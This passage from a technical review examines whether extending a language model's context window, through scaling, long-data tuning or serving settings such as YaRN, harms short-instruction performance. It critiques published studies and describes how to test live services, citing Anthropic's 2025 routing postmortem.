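The one-million-token model beat its original on average. However, the new tuning data included three sets of maths problems and three of code, with answers refined by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the MATH score rose by 7.9 points. Without MATH, the averages are 65.0 for the original and 64.3, 63.5 and 63.5 for the extended models. A loss of 1 to 2 points is small for an extension of up to 32 times. A row for the original model with the same tuning would have helped to separate the harm done by extension from the benefit of the new data, which the table can't do.

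In the same tests, ProLong averaged only 40.81 and scored 10.36 on HumanEval. Xu and colleagues treat this as heavy damage from its training, but ProLong started from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and they didn't test Llama 3. ProLong had trained on about 12 billion tokens of code repositories, so it presumably hadn't forgotten how to program. As with the LongReD HumanEval scores, the form of the answers is worth checking first.

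Large amounts of training may help too. Dong and colleagues note that two Meta projects, Llama 2 Long and Llama 3, each used more than 100 billion tokens to extend the context window, and some of the models' short-text skills held steady or improved. Their own runs used a hundredth of that. Few outside teams can afford that much training, so these results are weak evidence about the more quickly extended models that most people download.

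#### Long data in the form of questions

A 2026 result from ByteDance suggests that a model can avoid most of the loss without training on short data. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, from 32K to 128K tokens by training it on 5 billion tokens of questions and answers about long documents. With no short data, the short-task average fell only from 66.47 to 65.48. Replacing 20 percent of the training data with short data raised that average to 66.53 but lowered the long-document score from 57.70 to 55.57.

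The team credits the question-and-answer format, and another of its experiments supports that. When the model trained on copying out the text of whole documents instead, its score on long-document questions fell from 50.59 to 33.17. A further 5 billion tokens of instruction tuning raised it to 53.84. The copying had apparently taught the model something about long documents but made it worse at answering questions, and the tuning restored that ability. These results may not carry over to brief text requests, because they come from long inputs and a model that reads pages as pictures.

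### Learning to rely on the context

Drift and forgetting may not fully explain the losses. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that training on long text can also make a model rely more on its context and less on its weights. If a fact appears earlier in a document, the model can reduce its training loss by retrieving the fact from there, which weakens the training pressure to store it in the weights. The model may then lack the fact when a short prompt doesn't supply it.

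They tested this by pre-training small models, with 20 million to 750 million parameters, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of long books. Runs of the same model size differed only in the training window, which ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens. At all four model sizes, scores on short knowledge and language tests rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. When they kept the sequences long but removed the distant context, both the rise and the decline disappeared.

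These models had no position scaling and no earlier skills to forget, so neither of Dong and colleagues' causes can explain their decline. But training from scratch on books is very different from training a finished Llama model on a few billion more tokens. Uzunoglu and colleagues also point to two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, whose long versions (128K and 65K) do worse than their short ones (4K and 8K) on common benchmarks. That comparison is weaker, because released versions can differ in more than their training window.

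Their second experiment is closer to the tuning of a finished model. They tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, and put eight documents before each question. In some runs all eight came from the question's subject, and in others none did. The models trained with relevant documents did better when a test question came with supporting text, but worse when it came with no text or with text that supported a wrong answer.

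A tester can check for this by asking both models each factual question twice, once on its own and once after a passage that contains the answer. If the extended model does worse than the original on the bare questions but better when the passage is there, it has probably come to rely on the context. That reliance should hurt the model less on a request for five cat names in alphabetical order than on a trivia question, because the request needs little stored knowledge.

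## Losses and gains from long instruction data

Each example in long instruction data pairs a long document with a request and a good answer. Developers add these examples during tuning so that a model with an extended context window learns to use it, but they may make the model worse at short prompts. The evidence conflicts. Bai and colleagues saw no loss on MT-Bench when they added long examples, while Si and colleagues saw a loss after cutting the short examples to a tenth. A later study reports that long data improves a model's performance on short tasks.

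Much of the conflict between studies comes from their different baselines. Some studies tune copies of the same extended-context model on long or short data, and others compare a finished long-context model with the original model. A few compare several long datasets only with each other, which ranks them but can't show whether any of them harms performance.

### Five datasets on one extended model

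In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned five copies of the ProLong base model, which Gao and colleagues had already extended to a 512K-token context. Each copy got a billion tokens of instruction data. Two got short instructions (UltraChat and Tulu-v2), and three got long ones (LongAlpaca; LongMIT, whose questions need facts from several places; and ChatQA2, which has questions about documents). They tested every copy on nine capability benchmarks. The last column below leaves out two of these, for reasons explained after the table.

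| Instruction set | Mean length (tokens) | Passes through the set | Average of nine | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (short) | 568 | 8.5 | 53.41 | 51.6 |
| Tulu-v2 (short) | 1,759 | 1.7 | 57.48 | 55.8 |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 8.9 | 58.20 | 55.2 |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 0.2 | 57.83 | 55.7 |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 0.8 | 58.33 | 55.2 |

All three long datasets beat both short ones on the average of nine, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that tuning on long data improves short-context performance. But the best long dataset leads Tulu-v2 by only 0.85 points, while Tulu-v2 leads UltraChat, the other short dataset, by 4.1. The choice of short dataset seems to matter more than whether the data is long.

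The datasets also differ in much more than length. A billion tokens is about 1.8 million UltraChat conversations but only about 12,700 LongMIT examples, so the UltraChat copy trained on over a hundred times as many answers as the LongMIT copy. The UltraChat and LongAlpaca copies went through their data more than eight times, while the LongMIT copy trained on a fifth of its dataset once. The datasets also cover different subjects. The UltraChat copy solved 33 percent of the HumanEval programming problems and the Tulu-v2 copy solved 49 percent, probably more because of how much code each dataset contains than because of length.

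The table also has no row for the ProLong base model before tuning, or for the original Llama 3 with the same tuning. "Improves" therefore means "scores higher than the copies tuned on UltraChat or Tulu-v2". The experiment can't show whether any of the five copies is better or worse at short tasks than the model Meta released.

#### A small maths sample

The GSM8K scores in the main table are 54.69, 59.38, 62.50 and 68.75, which appears twice. These match 35, 38, 40 and 44 correct answers out of 64. None of the four scores is possible on the full test, which has 1,319 problems. For example, 824 correct answers would give 62.47 percent and 825 would give 62.55. The appendix describes the prompt (four worked examples and step-by-step reasoning) but gives no sample size.

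If the GSM8K sample was 64 problems, the 95 percent confidence interval around each score is about 12 points either way. In that case, ChatQA2 solved four more problems than Tulu-v2, which accounts for 0.69 points of its 0.85-point lead on the nine-benchmark average.

Without GSM8K, the long datasets still lead Tulu-v2, by 0.04 to 0.8 points. That lead comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model reads a passage and predicts its last word. The long datasets score 4.6 to 7.3 points higher on it, probably because long data teaches models to use the preceding text closely. This gain is real, but someone giving a short instruction wouldn't notice it. Without either benchmark, Tulu-v2 leads all three long datasets by at most 0.6 points.

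The averages also hide a loss on PIQA, where the LongMIT copy scored 68.3 and the other four scored between 75.2 and 76.8. None of the nine benchmarks measures instruction following, so the results can't show whether the models got better or worse at short instructions.

#### Prompt or memory

Zheng and colleagues' other finding is more convincing. They asked questions such as whether the city of Shijiazhuang is in China, after a sentence saying that it is a new city in the USA. The UltraChat copy gave the true answer 99.8 percent of the time and the ChatQA2 copy 50 percent. They then tried different mixtures of the two datasets on three more subjects. These are the percentages of true answers:

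| UltraChat : ChatQA2 | Technology | Celebrities | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 59 | 65 | 77 |
| 9 : 1 | 51 | 62 | 71 |
| 5 : 5 | 39 | 53 | 62 |
| 0 : 10 | 34 | 44 | 48 |

Tuning on more long data made the model more likely to follow the prompt when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. The change isn't smooth (on technology, a 6:4 mixture scored 50 and an 8:2 mixture scored 44), but the overall direction is clear in all three subjects.

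The ChatQA2 copy deferred more to the prompt than the UltraChat copy did, but this doesn't look like forgetting, because it also recalled more facts. On 200 general-knowledge questions, it scored 50.6 percent and the UltraChat copy scored 40.7. Uzunoglu and colleagues, however, found that models tuned with relevant documents did worse when a question came with no accompanying text.

Whether accepting a prompt's claims is a fault depends on the request. The geography prompt begins "You should know the new geography knowledge", so a model that follows instructions closely might reasonably accept the claims that follow. Users want a model to accept what they tell it about changes since its training, but not to accept a mistake in an article they paste in. A tester should therefore include both kinds of prompt and score them separately.

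To see which parts of the network had changed, Zheng and colleagues swapped layers between the two copies. Giving the UltraChat copy the ChatQA2 copy's attention layers raised its GSM8K score from 54.7 to 67.8, and the reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 copy's score from 68.8 to 65.2. Swapping the feed-forward layers changed scores on a test of capital cities by about 2 points, in the same directions. They take this as evidence that long data improves both kinds of layer. But UltraChat was the weaker short dataset, so the swaps may show only that ChatQA2 is better than UltraChat. The two GSM8K scores after the swaps also aren't possible with a sample of 64 problems, so the scores before and after may come from different sets of problems.

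### Tuning with no short data

Zheng and colleagues suggest that long instruction data does less harm than long raw text because each answer directs the model to the few relevant facts in a document. If they are right, a developer could leave out short data altogether, as two other studies tried.

In WildLong, Li and colleagues tuned two finished chat models using only long examples, 150,000 in total. The average score on five short tests barely moved for Llama-3.1-8B and fell 0.8 points for Mistral-7B, whose position settings they had also changed.

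Li and colleagues based their instructions on real conversations between people and a chatbot. They had GPT-4 extract details such as the task, tone, output format and constraints, then combined these details in new ways. GPT-4 turned each combination into a request about a new document. The long examples may therefore train some of the same skills as short instruction data, including attention to form.

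The other is WildLong's low learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and WildLong's was a twentieth of Zheng and colleagues' peak rate for Mistral and a fortieth for Llama. A model whose weights move so little has less chance to lose existing abilities. WildLong's results may not hold for testers who raise the rate to get more from the long data.

The five-test average rules out a collapse in instruction following but not a moderate loss. If the other four tests each rose by 1 point, IFEval could fall by 3.5 points and the average would still rise by the reported 0.1. Li and colleagues' IFEval figure is also an average, taken over the strict and loose scores per prompt and per instruction.

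In the other study, from ByteDance, Wang and colleagues used questions about long documents to continue pre-training a model that reads images and text. With no short data, scores fell on five of six short benchmarks, by 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 3.7 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. The sixth benchmark, on real-world photographs, rose by 3.9 points, so the average of all six fell by only a point.

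Replacing 20 percent of the long data with short data restored the short average but lowered the score on long documents by about 2 points. With 40 percent, the short average was 0.3 points below the original model's, and the long-document score fell by only 0.7 points. The smaller drop with more short data is odd, so differences of a point or so are probably noise. Short averages for every mixture from 20 to 80 percent short data lie within half a point of each other, which suggests that a small amount of short data is enough for most of the recovery.

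Wang and colleagues trained their final model without short data because their goal was long documents, and they recommend 40 percent short data to anyone who cares more about short tasks. All six short benchmarks involve images, and none tests instruction following.

### Nine long datasets compared

*LongForge*, from Tencent, is the most careful of these studies about noise. Its researchers built two long datasets and compared them with seven earlier ones, including LongAlign, LongAlpaca and the examples from *LongReward* (2024). They tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,048 examples from each dataset. They did this three times with different random seeds, which changed both the sample of examples and the training run. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs:

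| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, nine short tests | Qwen3.5-4B, nine short tests | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongAlign | 59.9 ± 0.4 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 47.1 ± 4.5 |
| LongAlpaca | 61.9 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 42.7 ± 6.3 |
| LongReward | 59.8 ± 0.8 | 66.1 ± 1.0 | 44.6 ± 2.9 |
| SEALONG | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 60.2 ± 1.9 | 34.3 ± 5.6 |
| LongMIT | 58.8 ± 0.8 | 65.6 ± 0.1 | 51.3 ± 2.8 |
| LongMagpie | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 0.2 | 48.5 ± 9.1 |
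| LongFaith | 59.3 ± 1.3 | 64.8 ± 0.7 | 43.1 ± 8.1 |
| LongForge-1 | 62.4 ± 0.5 | 68.0 ± 0.3 | 53.6 ± 4.6 |
| LongForge-N | 64.5 ± 0.2 | 68.4 ± 0.1 | 60.1 ± 1.2 |

The choice of long dataset changed the average score on short tests by more than 8 points on both models, far more than the spread between runs, so it is hard to generalize about the effect of long instruction data. Averages over nine tests are fairly steady, but scores on single tests can vary a lot between runs. MMLU scores after LongMagpie tuning had a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so a team that trained once could have reported anything from a very poor result to a good one.

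The researchers conclude that their datasets don't hurt short-context ability more than the others do. That is a fair reading, and LongForge-N is clearly ahead on Llama. But the table has no row for the untuned models or for a copy tuned on short data, so the datasets could still do harm. The lowest MMLU score, 34.3, is not far above the 25 that guessing would give. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the tuning destroyed knowledge or the models failed to answer in the form the test expected.

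LongForge-N puts about five questions on each document into one conversation, and only the first turn contains the document. LongForge-1 has one question per document. Llama scored 2 points higher on the short-task average and 5.5 points higher on GSM8K when trained on LongForge-N than when trained on LongForge-1. This may be because each LongForge-N example gives the model several answers to learn from. The later turns may also help because they look more like ordinary chat, in which a short request follows earlier text.

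The LongAlpaca results again show that these benchmarks can't replace a test of instructions. LongAlpaca beat LongAlign on them by about 2 points with both models and ranked first of all nine datasets with Qwen, but it did clearly worse than LongAlign on MT-Bench. In the LongForge analysis, only 57 percent of the reasoning steps in LongAlpaca's answers follow from the document, the lowest share among the seven earlier datasets, compared with 91 percent for LongAlign.

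### How much short data to mix in

Instella is a three-billion-parameter model from the chip maker AMD, which published its training data as well as its weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, extended the finished chat model from 4K to 128K tokens. They raised the RoPE base twice, trained on 40 billion more tokens, and then tuned the model on a billion tokens of instructions. About 40 percent of that text was short:

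- 25 percent UltraChat
- 10 percent maths problems with solutions
- 3 percent practice questions for MMLU
- 2 percent instructions with constraints on the answer, from TÜLU 3

The other 60 percent was synthetic questions about books, web pages and scientific papers. The final stage repeated the original chat model's preference tuning, using only examples of up to 2,000 tokens.

| Model | IFEval | MT-Bench | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
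|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella, 4K | 71.4 | 7.2 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| Instella-Long, 128K | 68.8 | 6.8 | 57.4 | 55.5 |

The IFEval score fell by 2.6 points, or about 14 prompts if the score counts whole prompts. A drop of that size could be chance, depending on how many prompts changed between pass and fail, but MT-Bench fell too, and the two tests measure different things. The loss is most likely real but small. The table covers the whole process, so it can't show whether the positions, the extra pre-training or the long instructions caused the loss.

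Instella's loss is still mild for a model of this size. When Microsoft's researchers extended Llama-3.2-3B to a million tokens, IFEval fell by 16.9 points, and short instructions made up only about 5 percent of the text in their mix. Instella's larger share of short instructions may have helped, and so may AMD's reuse of some of the original model's tuning data, whereas Microsoft's team didn't have Meta's. The models and target context lengths differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

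A much smaller share of short examples may be enough to preserve performance on short tasks. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for a 128K window without changing its position settings. They used instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training favours those that earn a high reward. Short examples made up 10% of the tokens in both stages. On ten short benchmarks, including IFEval and IFBench, each run five times, most scores held steady or rose, and the drops were within the spread of the five runs. Larger shares of short data reduced the gains on long inputs.

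This is the best evidence that a model can learn from mostly long data and keep its IFEval score, but the training rewarded that skill directly. In the reinforcement learning stage, a program checked whether answers to short prompts met the prompts' constraints, as IFEval does. Pyatkin and colleagues found that such rewards can raise IFEval scores while AlpacaEval scores fall. None of the ten short benchmarks uses a judge to rate open-ended answers, so they could miss a similar drop.

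#### Shares of text and shares of examples

Mixing ratios are easy to misread because some count tokens and others count examples. When long examples average 30,000 tokens and short ones 600, short examples that make up 10 percent of the tokens make up about 85 percent of the examples.

The same gap appears in *LoongRL*, where short maths problems are 24 percent of the training examples but less than 2 percent of the input text.

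The number of short examples may matter more than their share of the text. In instruction tuning, the model usually learns only from the answer tokens, so a 30,000-token document contributes as much as a one-line request if both have 100-token answers. If so, Ramos and colleagues' 10 percent may be much more short data than it sounds. A developer who copies a published ratio should check which unit it uses and report the number of answer tokens from each kind of example.

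#### Short examples that teach long reading

Another way to protect short prompts is to use fewer long examples. In *Generalizing From Short to Long*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a Llama 2 model that already had a 64K window and tuned it on ShareGPT conversations and 800 examples of finding a planted sentence. When each example hid the sentence in about 1,000 tokens of unrelated essay, the model still found more than 90 percent of planted sentences in inputs of 32K tokens. It did better when the examples had 64K tokens of essay, especially on the hardest version of the task. Examples with no unrelated text gave worse results on long inputs.

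Training with a little distracting text teaches a model much of the skill of using a long context, at least for finding facts. Zhu and colleagues tested retrieval and long-document tasks, so a developer who adopts their method would still need to run IFEval to check short instructions. But examples of 1,000 tokens are closer in length to ordinary prompts than long examples are, and a developer can train on many more of them with the same compute.

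### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning on long inputs

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making it more likely to give answers like the better one in each pair. *LongReward* applied it to long documents, with another AI model rating the answers. This also improved scores on the short-instruction benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, which surprised the researchers. A model trained on a mix of long and short pairs did about as well on long tasks as one trained only on long pairs, and about as well on short instructions as one trained only on short pairs.

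This is one of the few reported gains on short instructions from long data. But an AI model rated the training answers and a judge model graded the tests. If both models score fuller answers higher, some of the gain may reflect that preference, and it is weak evidence that the trained model would still stop after five names when asked for five. An IFEval score or the median answer length would help to settle this.

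Training on short examples may also improve performance on long tasks. Liu and colleagues found that Instella's preference tuning improved the model's results on long tasks even though it used only short pairs. A developer mainly concerned with short prompts could therefore leave long documents out of preference tuning, as AMD did, and lose little.

Other studies of this kind give much less information about instructions. *LOGO* (2024) reports that its preference tuning kept or improved scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, and that an 80K version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct extended with ordinary instruction tuning did much worse on TruthfulQA than LOGO's 64K version. *Self-Taught Agentic Long Context Understanding* (2025) tunes a model to ask itself clarifying questions about a long input, and reports that science, maths and knowledge scores held up.

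Reinforcement learning on long inputs seems to do little harm to reasoning. *GoLongRL* (2026) trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on inputs of up to 160K tokens. The smaller one gained 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.3 on GPQA and about 1 on competition maths. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) rewarded a model for collecting the right evidence as it read, and found no clear loss on MMLU-Pro.

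Among the reinforcement learning studies here, only LoongRL and Ramos and colleagues report IFEval. LoongRL's larger model gained 1.1 points on MMLU but lost 2.6 on IFEval, a loss that MMLU alone would have missed. The short maths problems in its training mix would protect reasoning, but they give the model no practice at obeying limits on length or format.

### Which recipes have a test of short instructions

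| Recipe | Short data in the mix | Test of short instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | None in the long copies | None | |
| WildLong | None | IFEval, within an average of five | +0.1 (Llama), −0.8 (Mistral) |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 to 80% of tokens | None | |
| LongForge | None | None | |
| Instella | 40% of tokens | IFEval and MT-Bench | −2.6 and −0.4 |
| Ramos and colleagues | 10% of tokens | IFEval and IFBench | Any drop within the spread of five runs |
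| LongReward | With and without short pairs | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 | Gains |
| LoongRL | Under 2% of input tokens | IFEval | −0.3 (7B), −2.6 (14B) |
| GoLongRL, LOGO | Varies | None; knowledge and reasoning only | |

Claims that training on long data preserves or improves performance on short inputs are based mostly on knowledge and reasoning tests. Studies that test instructions report results ranging from a gain to a loss of 2.6 points, and the training recipes that most clearly protect short performance also include short instructions in some form. For now, the safer choice is a mix that includes short requests with explicit constraints, followed by preference tuning on short pairs.

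Zheng and colleagues' design could answer the question directly if the tester also ran IFEval and a judge on all five copies and added the original Llama-3-8B tuned on Tulu-v2. Comparing the copies would show how long instructions affect an extended model, and the added model would show how much the extension had already reduced performance on short instructions. Tuning each copy takes a billion tokens, a fortieth of ProLong's continued pre-training, so a team could also repeat each run with three seeds.

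## Losses that arise only when the model is served

Users can get worse answers to short instructions even from an extended model that was trained to follow them as well as the original does. The software that serves the model has its own position settings, and settings chosen for long inputs usually apply to 50-token requests too. These settings don't change the weights, so comparing checkpoints can't reveal the loss.

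### One factor for every request

Alibaba's Qwen models are a clear example of the problem because anyone who downloads one chooses these settings. Qwen3-4B, from 2025, handles 32,768 tokens natively and 131,072 with YaRN, according to Qwen's model card. The 2026 version, Qwen3.5-4B, handles 262,144 tokens natively and up to 1,010,000 with YaRN. To get the longer window, the user edits a few lines of the model's configuration file or adds them to the launch command. The most important line sets the scale factor, which is 4 in Qwen's example.

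The major open-source serving programs all use static YaRN, so the scaling factor stays at 4 whether a request has 50 tokens or 900,000. Qwen warns on the Qwen3.5 model card that this may hurt performance on shorter texts, and advises turning YaRN on only for long inputs. It also recommends a factor no larger than the job requires, such as 2 for a typical context of 524,288 tokens.

Qwen's *vLLM*, a guide to running Qwen3 with the serving program vLLM, advises leaving YaRN off if the average context is no longer than 32,768 tokens. The average is a crude test, though. If 60 percent of a service's requests have 500 tokens and the rest have 100,000, the average is about 40,000, so the rule permits YaRN and most users bear the loss without any benefit. If only 5 percent are long, the average is about 5,500, so the rule keeps YaRN off and the long requests don't fit. A company with both kinds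 of request does better to run two sets of servers, one with YaRN and one without, and send each request to the right set.

An edit to the configuration file stays in effect until someone undoes it, so a factor set for one long job can affect every short request that follows.

#### How large the loss is

Qwen doesn't report how much static YaRN reduces performance. The card for its larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, gives scores of 92.6 on IFEval and 76.5 on IFBench, but doesn't give scores on either benchmark with YaRN enabled.

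Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *AdaRoPE*, while trying to improve on YaRN. They took two base models with 8K windows, froze the weights, and turned on YaRN for a 64K window. The short tests were seven benchmarks in which the model chooses an answer or predicts a word.

| Model | Seven short tests | RULER, 8K inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original settings | 64.8 | 82.4 |
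| Llama-3-8B, YaRN on | 62.5 | 75.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, original settings | 64.9 | 48.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, YaRN on | 62.6 | 24.7 |

Both models lost a little over 2 points on the short tests. The losses were much larger on 8K inputs, which the original settings could handle, and SmolLM2's score there fell by half. After further training on 600 million tokens of books with YaRN on, Llama's short-test average recovered to 64.0. Turning YaRN on at launch skips that training, which leaves the model like ProLong's untrained checkpoint, which also lost points on short tests.

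Qwen3.5 should lose less on very short prompts because its native window is much longer. YaRN slows every RoPE pair that completes fewer than 32 turns within the native window. With an 8,192-token window, that includes every pair that takes more than 256 tokens per turn, and such a pair can rotate by up to 70 degrees between tokens 50 places apart. With a 262,144-token window, YaRN slows only pairs that take more than 8,192 tokens per turn, and these rotate by at most about 2 degrees over the same distance. Slowing them makes almost no difference to a 50-token prompt.

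YaRN's multiplier on attention scores still applies at every length, but it may not be the main cause of the loss. In SmolLM2, learning new rotation speeds while keeping a YaRN-style multiplier brought the short average back to 64.0, so the speeds probably caused most of the loss. That makes a large loss on short prompts unlikely for Qwen3.5, but this is a prediction from the formula. Running IFEval with scaling on and off would test it.

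### Factors that change with length

A server can avoid the cost to short prompts by matching the factor to the input. Peng and colleagues call this dynamic scaling. If the input has l tokens and the native window has L, the factor is

s = max(1, l/L).

Dynamic scaling uses a factor of 1 for any input that fits the native window, so it leaves the model unchanged on short prompts. Peng and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 without further training. On one long government report, it prevented the usual sharp rise in perplexity beyond the native window, though a single document is thin evidence about long inputs.

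Another approach is to store separate settings for short and long inputs. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that LongRoPE, which extends a model's window to about two million tokens, has a second set of scaling factors for short contexts to restore the model's original performance on them.

Both approaches require the input length in advance. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), YaRN caused no major loss at 4K, the models' training length, and still worked at 8K and 16K. But the researchers gave YaRN the final length in advance whenever it exceeded 4K. A chat server can measure the prompt, but the length of the answer and the number of later turns aren't known in advance.

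#### Crossing the switch point

Suppose a server uses a model's original settings up to 32,768 tokens and a factor of 4 beyond that. To avoid repeating work, it stores the key vectors of earlier tokens, already rotated, and reuses them on every turn. When the conversation passes 32,768 tokens, new queries rotate at the new speed, but the stored keys still have the old rotation. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the difference between the two angles is then

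m × θ_new − n × θ_old = (m − n) × θ_new − n × (θ_old − θ_new).

The first term is the correct angle, and the second is an error that grows with the key's position in the text. For example, suppose a pair used to rotate by 0.0001 radians per token and now rotates by 0.000025. The angle between a key at position 30,000 and a query at 33,000 should be 0.075 radians, but the mismatch makes it −2.175. The cosine drops from 1.00 to −0.57, so a token that should raise the score now lowers it.

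Processing the whole conversation again with the new settings fixes the problem exactly, but it delays that one turn. Even then, the model's behaviour may change partway through the conversation. If the user asked for one-sentence replies at the start, the model followed that instruction under one set of angles and must now follow it under another.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well models follow instructions on either side of a switch point. A tester could ask for five cat names in alphabetical order after 31,000 tokens of conversation, and again after 34,000. Repeating the test on a second server with a constant factor of 4 would show how much of any drop comes from the extra 3,000 tokens alone.

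Even a short question can cross the switch point if the model reasons at length before it answers. By default, vLLM limits Qwen3 to 40,960 tokens, with 32,768 reserved for output and 8,192 for the prompt. This limit exceeds the 32,768-token context length used in Qwen3's pre-training, so a model that reasons for long enough can run past its trained length mid-answer.

### Models with no setting to turn off

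The newest models may not need scaling. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, 2026, has a native window of more than one million tokens. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it combines linear and sparse attention, which use less memory on long inputs than comparing every token with every other. Users can't set a YaRN factor wrongly, but testers also can't make the simplest comparison, between the same model with and without scaling, because the long-context design is part of the model.

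Testers can compare the same model on different software. Qwen4 runs on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX, and an error in how one of them handles the new attention method could affect short prompts on that program alone. If four programs give nearly the same answers to a set of short prompts and the fifth doesn't, the fifth is the one to investigate.

Developers can also check whether a long-context model matches a shorter-context one. Alibaba did this with its Qwen2.5 models, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen releases open source model that handles 1 million input tokens* reports that the million-token versions matched their 128K counterparts on shorter texts. However, the two versions have different weights, so the comparison doesn't test how either is served.

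Hosted models are even harder to test. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with a one-million-token window by default. Qwen doesn't say in the model card whether the service uses YaRN, or whether it does so for every request. A customer can compare the service's short answers with those of the downloadable model run without YaRN, but the hosted version's built-in tools could also cause differences.

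### Short requests on the wrong servers

Running separate servers for short and long requests works only if each request reaches the right one. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing a version of its Claude Sonnet 4 model with a one-million-token window. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes what went wrong:

- On August 5, a routing error began sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for the one-million-token window. It affected about 0.8 percent of requests.
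- On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic sent more short requests to those servers.
- In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.
- On September 4, Anthropic deployed a fix, which reached its own platforms and Google Cloud by September 16.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server and got worse responses as a result. That share is much higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one such message. The errors were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually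 went there too. Some users therefore had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The postmortem doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. The cause could have been different position settings, attention method, or weights, or a fault in software that Anthropic hadn't finished. Short requests did worse on servers configured for long ones, but this isn't evidence that a long-context model is inherently weaker on short prompts.

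Anthropic says its tests missed the problem because it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited how engineers could inspect users' conversations. Two unrelated bugs began on August 25 and 26, one of which could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Because the three faults affected different platforms at different rates, the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Reports spiked on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change.

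An ordinary benchmark run would also have been unlikely to catch the error. Suppose the pass rate on short instructions were 10 percentage points lower on the wrong servers than on the right ones. If 0.8 percent of traffic went to the wrong servers, the average pass rate would fall by 0.08 points, and about 4 of IFEval's 541 prompts would reach a wrong server. If 16 percent did, the average would fall by 1.6 points, or about 9 prompts. In the Amazon experiments described earlier, moving the same model to a different number of GPUs changed the results on 36 prompts.

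### Testing the live service

To find such a loss, the tester has to compare servers directly instead of sampling from a mixture of them. The tester first runs a sensitive check for any difference, then checks for harm.

1. Start two servers from the same weight files, one with the long-context settings and one without. Use the same hardware, precision and chat template for both.
2. Confirm that the settings loaded. According to vLLM's *Context Extension*, the program no longer supports the older `--rope-scaling` option, which Qwen's guide for Qwen3 uses, and users must now pass the settings through `--hf-overrides`.
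3. Send both servers the same short prompts at temperature zero, and save each answer along with the probability of every token.
4. Give both servers the same finished answer, taken from the server without scaling, and compare the probabilities they assign to each of its tokens.
5. Run the unscaled server twice in the same way, to see how much the numbers move when nothing changes.
6. Run IFEval and any custom prompts with the sampling settings that users get, and count the prompts lost and gained.

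The fourth step is needed because answers that diverge early are hard to compare token by token. When both servers are given the same answer, a change in the probability of stopping after the fifth cat name can be seen even if neither server's own answer changes.

The token comparison is much more sensitive than IFEval, but a difference isn't necessarily a loss. If scaling changes the probabilities far more than a rerun does, the settings affect short prompts, and IFEval can then test whether the answers got worse. If the two servers' probabilities match almost perfectly, the YaRN settings probably didn't load, because the multiplier alone should change them.

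This kind of check also answers a criticism made after Anthropic's postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who complained about an "apparent absence of unit tests" and the plan to rely more on evaluations. He was writing about one of the other bugs, but a fixed set of prompts with saved probabilities works much like a unit test, and a few dozen prompts can detect a misconfigured server.

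#### After release

The tester should repeat the test for as long as the service runs, because the routing error began on a live service and got worse after a routine change. A company can send the short set to every group of servers each hour and record which server answered. It should also send the set through the public address that users use, since testing each server separately can't reveal a routing error. Each prompt should start a new conversation, and the tester should add a few longer conversations to catch sticky routing. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one.

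An outside customer can't choose the server and may not get token probabilities. But they can send 50 short prompts a day, save the answers, and check for sudden changes in the pass rate, answer length, and number of answers that don't stop when they should.

Anthropic had another public quality problem in spring 2026, this one unrelated to long-context servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the company's products, mainly Claude Code, and states that the API, which developers use to access the models directly, was unaffected. A test of the API would have missed the problem, so the tester also needs to run the short set through the finished product.

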